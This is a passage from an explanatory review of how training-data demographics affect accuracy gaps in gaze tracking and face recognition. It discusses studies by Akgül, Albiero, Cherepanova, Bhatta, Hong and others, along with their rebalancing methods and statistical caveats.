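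Parte and colleagues' result is good evidence that landmark accuracy doesn't differ greatly by gender or race when faces are at the same angle and resolution. It doesn't show that people of every race will get pictures of the same quality from the same camera. A developer can test for this by recording people with a range of skin tones where they will use the device, in dim and backlit rooms as well as bright ones, and counting the frames with no face found before averaging any landmark error. The unadjusted gap between skin tones in that test is the one users will experience, and adjusting for pose, resolution and brightness afterwards helps show what to fix.

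## Gaze tracking with few darker-skinned people in the training data

Akgül and colleagues labelled the people in two standard gaze datasets by ethnicity and gender, trained five published networks on one dataset and tested them on both. On the dataset that supplied the training images, all five networks made larger errors for people labelled Afro-American than for people labelled Caucasian. Skin tone might still matter less to a gaze tracker than to a face detector, because the iris stands out against the white of the eye whatever the colour of the surrounding skin. Three common remedies for unbalanced data changed the gap in errors only a little, and sometimes made it worse.

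### Who is in the two datasets

The networks were trained on Gaze360, a dataset that Kellnhofer, Recasens and colleagues (2019) describe in *Gaze 360*. People stood one to three metres from a panoramic camera and kept their eyes on a cross, which a researcher carried around them on a board. Software calculated each person's true gaze direction from the positions of their eyes and the cross. The researchers recorded 238 people, 185 of them outdoors, in nine sessions.

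GazeCapture, the other dataset, comes from an iPhone and iPad app that shows dots on the screen and films the user looking at them. Krafka, Khosla and colleagues collected it from 1,474 people for *Eye Tracking for Everyone* (2016), recruiting most of them through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Neither dataset had demographic labels, so Akgül and colleagues added them with the FairFace software and a human annotator, who marked doubtful ethnicities as "unsure".

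| Share of images | Gaze360 | GazeCapture |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 60.0% | 74.7% |
| Asian | 32.4% | 9.9% |
| Afro-American | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Unsure | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| Men | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| Women | 47.5% | 49.1% |

The Afro-American shares correspond to 12,950 of 197,588 images in Gaze360 and 178,250 of 2,445,504 in GazeCapture.

The labels are rough, and the race labels are only a loose guide to skin tone. In *FairFace* (2019), the software labelled race correctly for 73 to 87 per cent of faces in three test sets, and gender for 94 to 97 per cent. Akgül and colleagues don't explain how they reduced its seven racial groups to three. They also left out of their comparisons the GazeCapture images that the annotator was unsure about, which outnumber the whole Afro-American group. If many of these images were dim or blurred, the comparisons omit some of the hardest pictures.

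The main tables count images rather than people. Akgül and colleagues labelled 715 units in Gaze360, each consisting of one identity in one recording session, but the same person can appear under several identities. If 6.6 per cent of the dataset's 238 people were Afro-American, that would be about 16 people. If the groups are spread evenly, about 12 of them are in the training set and two or three in the test set. Although the dataset has almost 200,000 images, its training set may therefore include only about as many Afro-American people as a small wearable-tracker study has participants.

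The near-equal split between images of men and women may also be misleading. Kellnhofer and colleagues judged by eye that 58 per cent of the people in Gaze360 were women, but 47.5 per cent of the labelled images show women. If both figures are right, the dataset has fewer men than women, but the average man supplied about one and a half times as many images as the average woman.

### Errors on Gaze360

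Four of the five networks estimate gaze from a single image, and the fifth, MCGaze, uses a short run of video frames. The table gives each group's average error in degrees.

| Network | Caucasian | Asian | Afro-American | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.84 | 10.21 | 10.69 | 10.36 | 9.92 |
| MCGaze | 10.25 | 11.26 | 11.72 | 11.25 | 10.49 |
| L2CS-Net | 10.39 | 10.96 | 11.76 | 10.83 | 10.61 |
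| PureGaze | 10.71 | 11.06 | 12.25 | 11.26 | 10.88 |
| GazeTR | 10.18 | 11.36 | 11.72 | 11.12 | 10.49 |

The Afro-American group's error is higher than the Caucasian group's by between 0.85 degrees (CrossGaze) and 1.54 degrees (PureGaze and GazeTR), or 9 to 15 per cent. For someone 60 cm from a screen, that adds roughly a centimetre to an error of 10 or 11 cm. All five networks are far more accurate than always predicting the average direction, which Kellnhofer and colleagues found gives an error of 40.5 degrees for people looking within 90 degrees of the camera.

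Whatever size of error counts as acceptable, the share of acceptable frames was almost never higher for the Afro-American group than for the Caucasian group. To compare the groups, Akgül and colleagues calculated the Wasserstein distance, which adds up the differences between the two groups' whole distributions of errors. This distance equals the gap between the average errors only if one group does at least as badly as the other at every level of error. The two figures are almost identical in all five networks (0.847 and 0.846 for CrossGaze, for example).

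The gaze directions recorded as correct are also uncertain. Kellnhofer and colleagues checked them against a second camera mounted above the eye and found an average difference of 2.9 degrees, about twice the largest gap between the groups. This would distort the comparison only if the recording method was less accurate for one group, but the check covered just two people, too few to rule that out.

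Under-representation alone doesn't explain the errors well. Asian people supplied about a third of the images, yet every network had a larger error for them than for the Caucasian group. If each group's own error term in Rolf and colleagues' formula is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, this gap should be between five and six times as large for the Afro-American group as for the Asian group. Averaged over the five networks, it was about twice as large (1.35 against 0.70 degrees). Something other than group size probably raised the Asian group's error, perhaps eye shape or the light in particular recording sessions, and the same could be true of the Afro-American group.

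Every network had higher errors for men than for women, by 0.22 to 0.76 degrees. If the estimate by Kellnhofer and colleagues is right, the reason might be that the training data included too few different men, though it can't be that there were too few images of men.

### What the second dataset adds

Akgül and colleagues then ran the same networks on GazeCapture without retraining them, to see whether the gaps would appear with new people and a different kind of camera.

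| Network | Caucasian | Afro-American | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 16.79 | 21.16 | 4.37 |
| MCGaze | 40.82 | 37.70 | −3.11 |
| L2CS-Net | 18.10 | 19.72 | 1.62 |
| PureGaze | 16.37 | 18.57 | 2.20 |
| GazeTR | 19.51 | 19.95 | 0.44 |

The MCGaze figures can't be interpreted. Someone holding a phone 30 cm away and looking at a dot 10 cm from its camera is looking about 18 degrees away from the camera. A program that ignored the picture and always predicted that the person was looking at the camera would be wrong by about 18 degrees on that dot and by less on nearer ones. With an error of about 40 degrees, the network was no longer tracking gaze in any useful sense, so its lower error for the Afro-American group doesn't show that it worked better for them.

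The other four networks all did worse on the Afro-American group, as they had on Gaze360. But their errors of 16 to 21 degrees are also large, and may be little better than the fixed answer's. The networks were trained on people standing a metre or more away, and phone users are much closer. GazeCapture also records a point on the screen instead of a gaze angle, so Akgül and colleagues had to convert its labels, and any conversion mistake counts as the network's error.

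Men were harder to track than women in Gaze360, but this gap did not carry over to GazeCapture. On GazeCapture, CrossGaze and L2CS-Net were almost equally accurate for men and women, while PureGaze was 0.34 degrees worse for men and GazeTR was 0.57 degrees worse for women. The gap in Gaze360 may have come from something specific to that dataset.

### Thousands of frames from a few people

Akgül and colleagues report a statistically significant gap between the Caucasian and Afro-American groups for all five networks on Gaze360. But their t-test treats frames of the same person as independent. Lazic (2010) warns in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* that this mistake can make an analysis meaningless. Lazic found it in 12 per cent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 per cent.

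A standard correction shows how much this could matter. It multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of frames per person and ρ is the share of the variation in error that comes from differences between people. Gaze360 has about 720 frames per person with a known gaze direction. If ρ is only 2 per cent, the true standard error is nearly four times the one in the test. The published t-values for the five networks (each gap divided by its standard error) then fall from between 4.5 and 7.9 to between 1.2 and 2.0, and a result needs a value of about 2 to be significant. The real ρ is probably higher, because part of a gaze network's error stays nearly constant for each person, which is why per-user calibration works.

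The agreement among the five networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all had the same training participants and the same test participants. If one of the two or three Afro-American people in the test set stood in harsh sunlight, all five networks could have done worse on that person.

GazeCapture is better evidence that the gap is real, because it has more people, and different ones. Akgül and colleagues don't say whether they tested on the whole dataset, but their t-values fit its standard test set of 179,496 frames of 150 people. For the whole dataset, those values would imply an implausibly large spread of errors. About 11 of the 150 people would be in the Afro-American group. Even if ρ were 10 per cent, the gaps for CrossGaze and PureGaze would still be significant, but those for L2CS-Net and GazeTR would not.

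A sounder test would average each person's error before comparing people. Other researchers could do this, because Akgül and colleagues released their labels, code and trained networks.

### Three ways to rebalance without new people

Akgül and colleagues tried three remedies that change how much each group counts in training. The example calculations below use each group's share of all Gaze360 images.

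Oversampling copies randomly chosen images from the smaller groups until every group has as many as the largest. Each Afro-American image then appears about nine times and each Asian image nearly twice. Because the training set grows, the researchers reduced the learning rate η, which sets how far the network adjusts at each step:

η₊ = η × √(|D| / |D₊|)

Here |D| is the original number of images and |D₊| the number after copying. In Gaze360, the learning rate falls by about a quarter.

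Resampling keeps the training set the same size but changes the chance of drawing each image. The weight for group g is

w_g = N / N_g

where N is the total number of images and N_g the number from the group. The weights are about 1.7 for Caucasian images, 3.1 for Asian images and 15.3 for Afro-American images, so the three groups supply roughly equal numbers of draws. An Afro-American image comes up about five times as often as it would without the weights, while a Caucasian image comes up only a little more than half as often.

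Loss reweighting leaves the images alone and uses the same weights to multiply the network's mistakes, which training tries to reduce:

loss = (1/N) × Σ w_g × L(xᵢ, yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

L is the ordinary loss for image xᵢ, given the true direction yᵢ and the predicted direction ŷᵢ. A mistake on an Afro-American image counts about nine times as much as the same mistake on a Caucasian one.

The table shows the errors on Gaze360, in degrees, before and after resampling.

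| Network | Caucasian, before | Caucasian, after | Afro-American, before | Afro-American, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.84 | 10.06 | 10.69 | 11.26 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| MCGaze | 10.25 | 10.14 | 11.72 | 11.41 | 1.47 | 1.27 |
| L2CS-Net | 10.39 | 10.59 | 11.76 | 11.65 | 1.37 | 1.06 |
| PureGaze | 10.71 | 11.03 | 12.25 | 11.69 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| GazeTR | 10.18 | 10.24 | 11.72 | 11.65 | 1.54 | 1.41 |

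Resampling narrowed the gap in four networks and widened it in CrossGaze. On average, the gap fell from 1.35 to 1.12 degrees, more because the Caucasian group's error rose (by 0.14 degrees) than because the Afro-American group's error fell (by 0.10 degrees). On GazeCapture, resampling almost eliminated GazeTR's gap by raising its error for both groups, and more for the Caucasian group.

The other two remedies were no more reliable. Oversampling narrowed the gap on Gaze360 in three networks and widened it in two, including MCGaze, where the gap grew from 1.47 to 2.12 degrees. Loss reweighting narrowed the gap in CrossGaze, L2CS-Net and PureGaze and widened it slightly in GazeTR. It also raised MCGaze's error to between 17 and 18 degrees for all three ethnic groups.

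Akgül and colleagues ranked the remedies by how often each one improved a fairness measure. Out of 160 comparisons, resampling and loss reweighting each did so 77 times and oversampling 68 times. The count slightly understates the benefit, because many of the p-values were too extreme for an improvement to show. But some bad outcomes also counted as improvements. For example, when loss reweighting raised MCGaze's error by seven or eight degrees, the difference between Asian and Caucasian faces stopped being significant.

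Some of these changes may be due to chance. Akgül and colleagues trained each version five times because results vary between runs, according to *Gaze Estimation Diversity* (2026), the page where they share the networks. The paper's tables don't show how much the results varied. Resampling by gender gives a rough idea because it hardly changes the training data, with weights of 1.9 for men and 2.1 for women. It still moved the gender gap by 0.04 to 0.29 degrees, depending on the network. Resampling by ethnicity moved the gap between the Caucasian and Afro-American groups by 0.14 to 0.35 degrees in four networks and by 0.88 degrees in PureGaze. Only the PureGaze change is clearly larger than the changes from resampling by gender.

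Akgül and colleagues suggest that these methods address the quantity of images but not their quality. If low contrast or poor light makes the eyes harder to see in one group's pictures, giving those pictures more weight can lead the network to learn their noise. Copying pictures of about a dozen people also adds no new faces. As with facial expressions, new frames of the same people help less than new people do. When Krafka and colleagues trained a gaze tracker on GazeCapture, its error fell much faster as they added people than as they added frames.

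The researchers also point out that a group's images may share similar lighting or surroundings, and that rebalancing by ethnicity doesn't remove these similarities. This is a real possibility in Gaze360, where perhaps 16 Afro-American people took part in at most nine sessions.

### Other comparisons between groups

RealEye, which sells software that tracks gaze through a webcam, reported a larger gap across 5,375 sessions. The median error was 5.3 per cent of the screen's diagonal for the White group and 9.1 per cent for the Black group, or about 2 cm and 3.6 cm on a 40 cm screen. RealEye doesn't describe its training data, so it is unclear whether imbalance caused the gap. A program assigned the groups from each person's first webcam image. RealEye kept 708,272 valid samples from 913,699 images after removing outliers, which could have hidden some of the worst errors.

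*iCatcher+* (Erel, Shannon and colleagues, 2023) did better with a network that classifies whether a young child is looking left, right or away. The researchers trained it on videos from the United States, Senegal and families' own webcams, balancing the data by age, race or ethnicity, and gender. Its accuracy was close to that of human annotators and held up across racial and ethnic groups. They didn't train an unbalanced version for comparison, so balancing may not be the reason. Classifying gaze as left or right is also much easier than estimating its angle, and a network could be several degrees less accurate for one group without giving more wrong answers.

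An older study, *TabletGaze* (Huang, Veeraraghavan and Sabharwal, 2015), did vary whose data the software learned from. The researchers recorded 28 Caucasian and 23 Asian people looking at dots on a tablet, and used 41 of the 51 in their analysis. They trained a gaze estimator on one group alone, on both groups together, or on a half-and-half mix with as many people as the single group. They always tested it on a person whose data was not used in training. For both groups, the error was lowest after training on everybody and highest after training on the half-and-half mix.

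With the number of people fixed, training data from a person's own group was more useful than data from the other group, but adding the other group's data still helped. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of a person's own group to similar eye shapes. Glasses could explain part of it, since they raised the error by about 0.4 cm and only six of the Caucasian participants wore them. The study had no Black participants and only 12 women, and it used an older method based on hand-designed edge features. A modern network trained on far more people might depend less on whose eyes are in its training data.

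## Face recognition trained on different shares of women and men

Akgül and colleagues had to rebalance Gaze360 with the people already in it. Face recognition researchers have photographs of thousands of people, so they can choose how many women and men to include and train a new network for each mix. Recognition software is usually less accurate for women than for men, and men usually outnumber women in its training data. Varying the mix shows how far this imbalance explains the accuracy gap.

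### Seven mixes of women and men

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 networks, starting from two collections of web photographs. VGGFace2 has 8,631 people, 40 per cent of them women. MS1MV2 has 85,742 people, of whom software labelled 59,563 as men and 22,499 as women.

Seven training sets were made from each collection, VGGFace2 and MS1MV2: the full collection, a large balanced set that kept every woman and dropped the surplus men, and five smaller sets with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent women. Within each collection, the five smaller sets had the same number of people (3,477 for VGGFace2 and 22,499 for MS1MV2) and the same number of images, so any difference in their results comes from the mix of women and men.

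The researchers trained the same network design on every set with three loss functions, the formulas that score a network's mistakes. Softmax loss penalises the network for naming the wrong training person. Combined margin loss also requires the right person to score higher than the others by a clear margin, which pushes different people's embeddings further apart. Triplet loss compares three pictures and penalises the network unless a picture of one person is closer to another picture of that person than to a picture of somebody else.

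They tested the networks on three sets of images. The first was MORPH, a set of mugshot-style photographs that they split into Caucasian and African-American faces. The second was a set of high-quality laboratory photographs from the University of Notre Dame, and the third was IJB-B, which contains web images and video frames of very mixed quality. They compared women only with women and men only with men. They measured accuracy as the share of same-person pairs that a network recognised when its threshold allowed one false match in 100,000 different-person pairs.

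The table gives the MORPH results, in per cent, for MS1MV2 with combined margin loss, the most accurate combination.

| Women in training | Caucasian men | Caucasian women | Gap | African-American men | African-American women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 4.56 | 99.81 | 97.88 | 1.93 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 2.70 | 99.78 | 98.58 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 1.79 | 99.72 | 98.44 | 1.28 |
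| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 1.02 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 | −6.80 | 94.79 | 98.35 | −3.56 |

After training on equal numbers of women and men, the network missed same-person pairs more than three times as often for Caucasian women (2.55 per cent) as for Caucasian men (0.76 per cent).

In Albiero and colleagues' tables, the smallest gap usually came from a training set with more women than men, although they write in their abstract that it came from one with more men. For the combination above, the set with 75 per cent women gave the smallest gap in all four tests, as they acknowledge in their conclusion. Across all 24 combinations of collection, loss function and test, the smallest gap came from a set with more women in 18, from the balanced set in four and from a set with more men in one. In the remaining case, the network had failed completely.

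A smaller gap between men and women often came with lower accuracy. With triplet loss and VGGFace2, training on women alone almost closed the gap on African-American faces, with accuracy of 41.5 per cent for men and 40.4 per cent for women. The balanced set gave a larger gap but higher accuracy for both, at 69.1 and 49.5 per cent. Even with the best combination, the training set with the smallest gap gave the highest accuracy for women in only one of the four tests, and never for men or on average. The highest average accuracy came from balanced training in two tests and from training on 75 per cent men in the other two.

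More data from a person's own group didn't always help, either. Men's accuracy was highest with all-male training in 20 of the 24 combinations, but women's was highest with all-female training in at most six. Training on men's photographs evidently helped the networks recognise women. When the researchers removed 37,064 men from MS1MV2 to balance it, Caucasian women's accuracy with combined margin loss fell from 99.39 to 99.09 per cent. With softmax loss, though, removing men raised accuracy for both genders in every test.

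Some of these differences are too small to rely on. Albiero and colleagues describe one training run for each combination. In the table above, African-American women's accuracy goes up, down, up and down again as the share of women rises. On the Notre Dame photographs, the best networks scored above 99.9 per cent for nearly every mix, which leaves almost no gap to measure.

Label errors could lower accuracy far more than any mix of women and men. When trained on VGGFace2 with combined margin loss, the network recognised 0.01 per cent of the same-person pairs in IJB-B. The researchers suspected that VGGFace2 had too few people, so they retrained on the same number of people from MS1MV2, with about a fifth as many images. Accuracy rose to 41.87 per cent for men and 20.58 per cent for women. They concluded that VGGFace2 probably contained many photographs under the wrong name.

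### Why women's scores can stay worse with equal data

Two images of the same person should get a high similarity score and images of two different people a low one, but the two score distributions overlap, so any threshold in the overlap causes errors.

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review by research groups at Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, reports that two pictures of different women tend to get higher similarity scores than two pictures of different men, while two pictures of the same woman tend to get lower scores than two of the same man. The score distributions for same-person and different-person pairs are therefore closer together for women.

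The invented figures below show the effect. In this example, different-person and same-person scores follow bell-shaped distributions with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.12 respectively, and the threshold is 0.40 for everyone.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average different-person score | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Average same-person score | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| False matches | 9 in 100,000 | 37 in 100,000 |
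| False non-matches | 0.6% | 1.5% |

A shift of three or four hundredths in the averages quadruples women's false matches and more than doubles their false non-matches. Raising the women's threshold to 0.43 would lower their false matches to the men's rate but increase their false non-matches to 2.8 per cent.

Albiero and colleagues seem to have set a separate threshold for each gender, so the whole gap they found between women and men appears as false non-matches. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), the international standard recommends using one threshold for everyone and comparing both error rates. That is closer to how most systems work, and it would show part of the same gap as false matches.

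Researchers measure the separation of two distributions with d-prime:

d′ = (average₁ − average₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. In the example, d-prime between same-person and different-person scores is 5.9 for men and 5.2 for women.

Training on more women can improve how a network processes women's faces, but it can't add information missing from a picture. If hair covers a woman's face differently in two photographs, the photographs will look less alike however many women were in the training set. The review's research groups checked several other possible causes of the gap, and matching women and men on face width, variation in face height and the ratio of the two had no noticeable effect on it.

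### How much of the face is visible

The amount of visible face did affect accuracy. In most of MORPH's pictures of women, the face filled 25 to 45 per cent of the cropped image, against 45 to 70 per cent for men, mainly because women's hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face. The researchers masked the edges of every picture and matched each woman's picture to a man's with nearly the same visible area. Women's false non-match rate on MORPH was then equal to men's or slightly lower, but their false match rate was still higher.

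Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, traced part of the remaining difference to beards. Software found facial hair in 70 per cent of MORPH's pictures of Caucasian men and 90 per cent of its pictures of African-American men. A bearded man and a clean-shaven man look less alike than two clean-shaven men, so beards lower the similarity scores between pictures of different men, which reduces false matches.

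The researchers removed pictures of bald people and people with facial hair. They then paired each woman's picture with the man's picture whose hair covered the most similar area, keeping only close matches. They tested ArcFace, a widely used network trained on the unbalanced MS1MV2, and a similar network trained on equal numbers of women and men. The table gives d-prime between the women's and men's distributions on MORPH, where 0 means no gap.

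| Network | Faces | Different-person gap, before | After | Same-person gap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Caucasian | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| ArcFace | African-American | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| Balanced training | Caucasian | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.260 | 0.028 |
| Balanced training | African-American | 0.410 | 0.085 | 0.375 | 0.042 |

Changing the test pictures reduced the gap much more than changing the training data. Before the matching, the network trained on balanced data had a smaller gap than ArcFace in only one of the four comparisons.

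However, the matching left only 684 pictures of each gender for Caucasian faces and 2,127 for African-American faces. To check whether the result was due to chance, Bhatta and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size. For African-American faces and ArcFace, the different-person gap in those subsets averaged 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so the fall to 0.129 is certainly not due to chance. The evidence for the same-person results is much weaker. The gap in the random subsets averaged 0.305 with a standard deviation of 0.147, so the matched result of 0.003 is only about two standard deviations away. For Caucasian faces, the matched result was 1.6 standard deviations away. Bhatta and colleagues flag some same-person results as unreliable because there were so few same-person pairs.

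The gap between women and men will return at a passport gate, where women wear their hair as usual, unless the software can handle different hairstyles or the operator asks people to tie their hair back.

### Web photographs and balanced beards

MORPH's photographs have controlled lighting and a plain background, but Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, tried a similar method on web photographs. They showed that the number of people and of pictures per person in a test set hardly changes the score distributions when software compares one pair at a time. Sets of 200 people with 15 pictures each, 100 with 20 and 50 with 25 gave almost the same distributions. They argue that a fair test set should instead balance head pose, brightness and image quality. They built one with 177,227 pictures of 8,321 people by keeping only fairly frontal,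 well-exposed and sharp images.

Balancing the visible face area in these pictures reduced the same-person gender gap by only about 24 per cent on average, and not at all for Indian faces. The different-person gap shrank for Black faces and grew for Indian and White ones. The different-person gap for White faces grew by 88 per cent, but it was tiny to begin with (a d-prime of 0.02 to 0.04). Also removing bearded men raised the same-person gap for Black faces to more than double its original size. Hairstyle therefore explains much less of the gap in web photographs than in mugshots, where other conditions are nearly constant.

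If beards affect scores, training on a better mix of bearded and clean-shaven men might reduce the effect. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024) tested this in *Can the Accuracy Bias by Facial Hairstyle Be Reduced Through Balancing the Training Data?* with 5,000 men who each had 12 clean-shaven and 12 bearded pictures. Each training set included 12 pictures of each man and the same 60,000 pictures of 5,000 women, and the proportion of bearded pictures varied between sets. They trained on each set five times.

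| Training pictures of men | Both clean-shaven | One bearded | Both bearded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean-shaven | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 |
| Half and half | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 |
| All bearded | 5.16 | 4.52 | 5.50 |

For pairs of Caucasian men, the balanced set improved the hardest comparison, one bearded picture against one clean-shaven, from a d-prime of 4.76 to 5.00. A higher d-prime means same-person and different-person scores are better separated. But the gap between the easiest and hardest comparisons was 0.65, about the same as the 0.60 with clean-shaven training. Larger training sets of up to 12 million images raised every d-prime and widened the differences between them.

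How the researchers achieved a given mix also mattered. Networks trained on men who each appeared both with and without a beard always did better than networks trained on some men who always had beards and others who never did. The networks learned which changes to ignore from varied images of each person.

### Searching for one face among many

The experiments so far concern verification, in which software compares two pictures. In identification, it searches a collection of known faces, called a gallery, for the best match. In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) varied the share of women and men among the people in the training set, the training pictures and the gallery. They used the CelebA dataset of celebrity pictures and six combinations of network and loss function.

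The first experiment used 3,967 people with about 18 pictures each in every training set and varied only the share of women. For the smallest network, the table gives the percentage of test pictures whose closest picture in a balanced gallery showed the same person.

| Women among training people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.8 | 88.7 |
| 10% | 96.8 | 92.4 |
| 50% | 96.1 | 94.0 |
| 90% | 94.1 | 93.9 |
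| 100% | 91.8 | 93.8 |

The first 397 women in the training set raised women's accuracy by 3.7 points, and the next 1,587 raised it by only 1.6. Going from half women to all women slightly lowered women's accuracy. The gap between women's and men's accuracy closed at about 90 per cent women in all six combinations. Albiero and colleagues also found the smallest gap with mostly women in the training set, but at 75 per cent for their best combination.

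Next, the researchers kept 3,967 women and 3,967 men in training and varied the number of pictures of each gender. Accuracy for a gender dropped sharply when there were only three or four pictures of each person. One of the larger networks scored 75.3 per cent for women after training on 14,000 pictures of 3,967 women, but 88.6 per cent after training on 14,000 pictures of 793 women. In expression and gaze tracking, however, training on more people with fewer frames each gave better results than training on fewer people with more frames each.

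Part of the reversal came from a common training method that draws every person equally often, which repeatedly shows the network the same three or four pictures. Without this method, the two kinds of imbalance had similar effects in most of the retrained networks. Recognition also depends on learning how one person's appearance varies, which takes several different pictures of that person.

The mix of women and men in the gallery also affected accuracy, often in the opposite direction to the training mix. Networks rarely confuse a woman with a man, so each woman added to the gallery is another possible false match for the other women. In one network, women's accuracy fell from 95.0 per cent with 41 women in the gallery to 92.0 per cent with 406. Adding more pictures of each woman to the gallery helped, since any of them could be the right match.

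These effects can go unnoticed because developers often split one dataset at random into training and test sets, which gives both the same imbalance. When Cherepanova and colleagues tested their smallest network with a balanced gallery, it made 1.0 to 2.4 times as many errors on women as on men, depending on the training mix. When the training and test sets had the same share of women, the ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 at every mix from 10 to 90 per cent women. A developer using a random split would therefore have concluded that the mix hardly mattered.

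The researchers also tested untrained networks with random weights. These were more accurate for men on a balanced gallery, so some of the gap came from the pictures, or from the way such networks process them, rather than from the training data.

### The gender gap in newer systems

These experiments used networks that are several years old, and more accurate ones have smaller gaps in some tests. When Wu and Bowyer compared five networks on difficult pictures, the accuracy gap between White men and White women fell from 9.6 points in the least accurate network to 3.0 points in the most accurate, which was deeper and had a larger training set. For Black and Indian faces, the most accurate network did slightly better on women than on men.

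*Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) reports that accuracy still tends to be higher for men, and that balancing the numbers of people and images in training doesn't appear to be an effective way to equalise it. Kotwal and Marcel conclude in their review that balanced training does reduce differences between groups to some extent, but that imbalance doesn't fully explain those differences, and that discarding people from the larger group can lower accuracy for everyone.

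In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, the false match rate for women was 1.7 to 2.7 times that for men across six recognisers. The test set had equal numbers of women and men, but Wu and Bowyer found that it doesn't control for head pose, brightness or image quality, so these may account for part of the difference.

Systems in use can have much larger gaps. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search more than 19 million custody photographs. At a lower threshold setting, searches produced false positives for 0.4 per cent of Black men and 9.9 per cent of Black women, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The supplier's training data isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether its mix of women and men contributed to the gap. The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it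 says showed no statistically significant bias.

### What carries over to a tracker trained on ten people

Apart from training sets with no women, the fewest women in any set was 397 in Cherepanova and colleagues' study and 870 in Albiero and colleagues'. A training set of ten people includes far fewer women than either. Recognition accuracy for women rose most steeply between zero and 397 women, but neither study tested any number in between, so it isn't known how much the first two or five women contribute.

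The target of 75 or 90 per cent women doesn't transfer to face tracking. It varied with the loss function and the test pictures even with thousands of people. It also depends partly on false matches between women with similar faces, an error that trackers don't make because they don't compare people. Similar faces probably make tracking easier, because what a tracker learns from one woman then applies to the next. Xuan and colleagues suspected that resemblance among their participants had helped SpecTracle in this way.

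Hair may affect both face recognition and face tracking, but not always in the same direction. Beards make men easier to tell apart, while Zhang and colleagues found that facial hair over the lips made their headset's camera images less useful. Long hair over the cheeks could block side cameras like SpecTracle's. A tracker could therefore be worse for men or for women depending on where its cameras are. The gaze networks in the previous section were worse for men on Gaze360. Face detection is closer to tracking than recognition is, and Moussi and colleagues found that leaving one sex out of the training set lowered detection performance by no more than two points.

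Ozturk and colleagues' finding about variety within each person is easier to apply in a small study. A team can record each participant with hair tied back and loose, or with and without glasses, instead of in only one style.

Using five women and five men also makes held-out-person testing fairer, because every participant then has four others of the same gender in training. The comparison between women and men becomes only slightly more precise. If errors vary between people as much as in SpecTracle, the gap in error would have to reach about 0.66 mm to be statistically significant, compared with 0.75 mm for SpecTracle's six men and three women.

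## Face recognition when one racial group is missing or scarce in training

When an audit finds that face recognition software works badly for one racial group, the usual advice is to collect more pictures of people from that group. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) tested this advice in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*. They trained a network on images of people from a single group, added people from a second group a few at a time, and retrained the network from scratch after each addition. For example, a sequence could start with 200 African-American people and add East Asian people 50 at a time. Every group served as the starting group and as the added group. In some sequences the starting and added groups were the same, which showed how much of an improvement came simply from having more people.

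Most of the gender experiments kept the training set the same size, so adding women meant removing men. Hong and colleagues only added to the set, which is closer to what a company would do with data it has already paid for. They started with a single group, which a company would rarely do, because this makes the effect of each addition easy to see.

### Three datasets, three networks and one measure

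The researchers repeated the experiment on datasets of very different sizes.

| Dataset | Training people per group | Pictures of each person | Test people per group | Source of the group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 180 | 25 | 20 | Software |
| VMER | 400 | 108 | 24 | Human annotators |
| BUPT | 5,000 | 18 | 3,000 | Nationality and software |

Each dataset has four groups, roughly Black, East Asian, South Asian and White people, although the names vary. The test people for BUPT come from a companion dataset, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW). The labels are imperfect; *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* reports that RFW listed a few people under more than one ethnicity.

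Hong and colleagues trained three kinds of network. SE-ResNet is a standard 50-layer image network with extra blocks that reweight its internal features. CenterLoss adds a penalty when a picture's embedding lies far from the centre of that person's embeddings. SphereFace is trained to keep a wide angle between the embeddings of different people.

The best threshold moved every time the training data changed, so the researchers used the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. The curve plots the share of same-person pairs accepted against the share of different-person pairs accepted as the threshold falls. The area under it is the probability that a random pair of pictures of one person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair showing two different people. Suppose three same-person pairs score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four different-person pairs score 0.5, 0.3,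 0.2 and 0.1. The same-person pair scores higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds of pair perfectly.

AUC can hide differences that matter at the strict thresholds real systems use. In the previous section's invented example of men's and women's scores, the AUC would be 0.99998 for men and 0.99988 for women, a difference of only 0.0001, even though the women had four times as many false matches.

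### What the added people did

Adding people from any group to the training set raised the AUC for every group, on all three datasets and with all three networks. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the size of modern networks, which can learn new faces without getting worse at recognizing the old ones.

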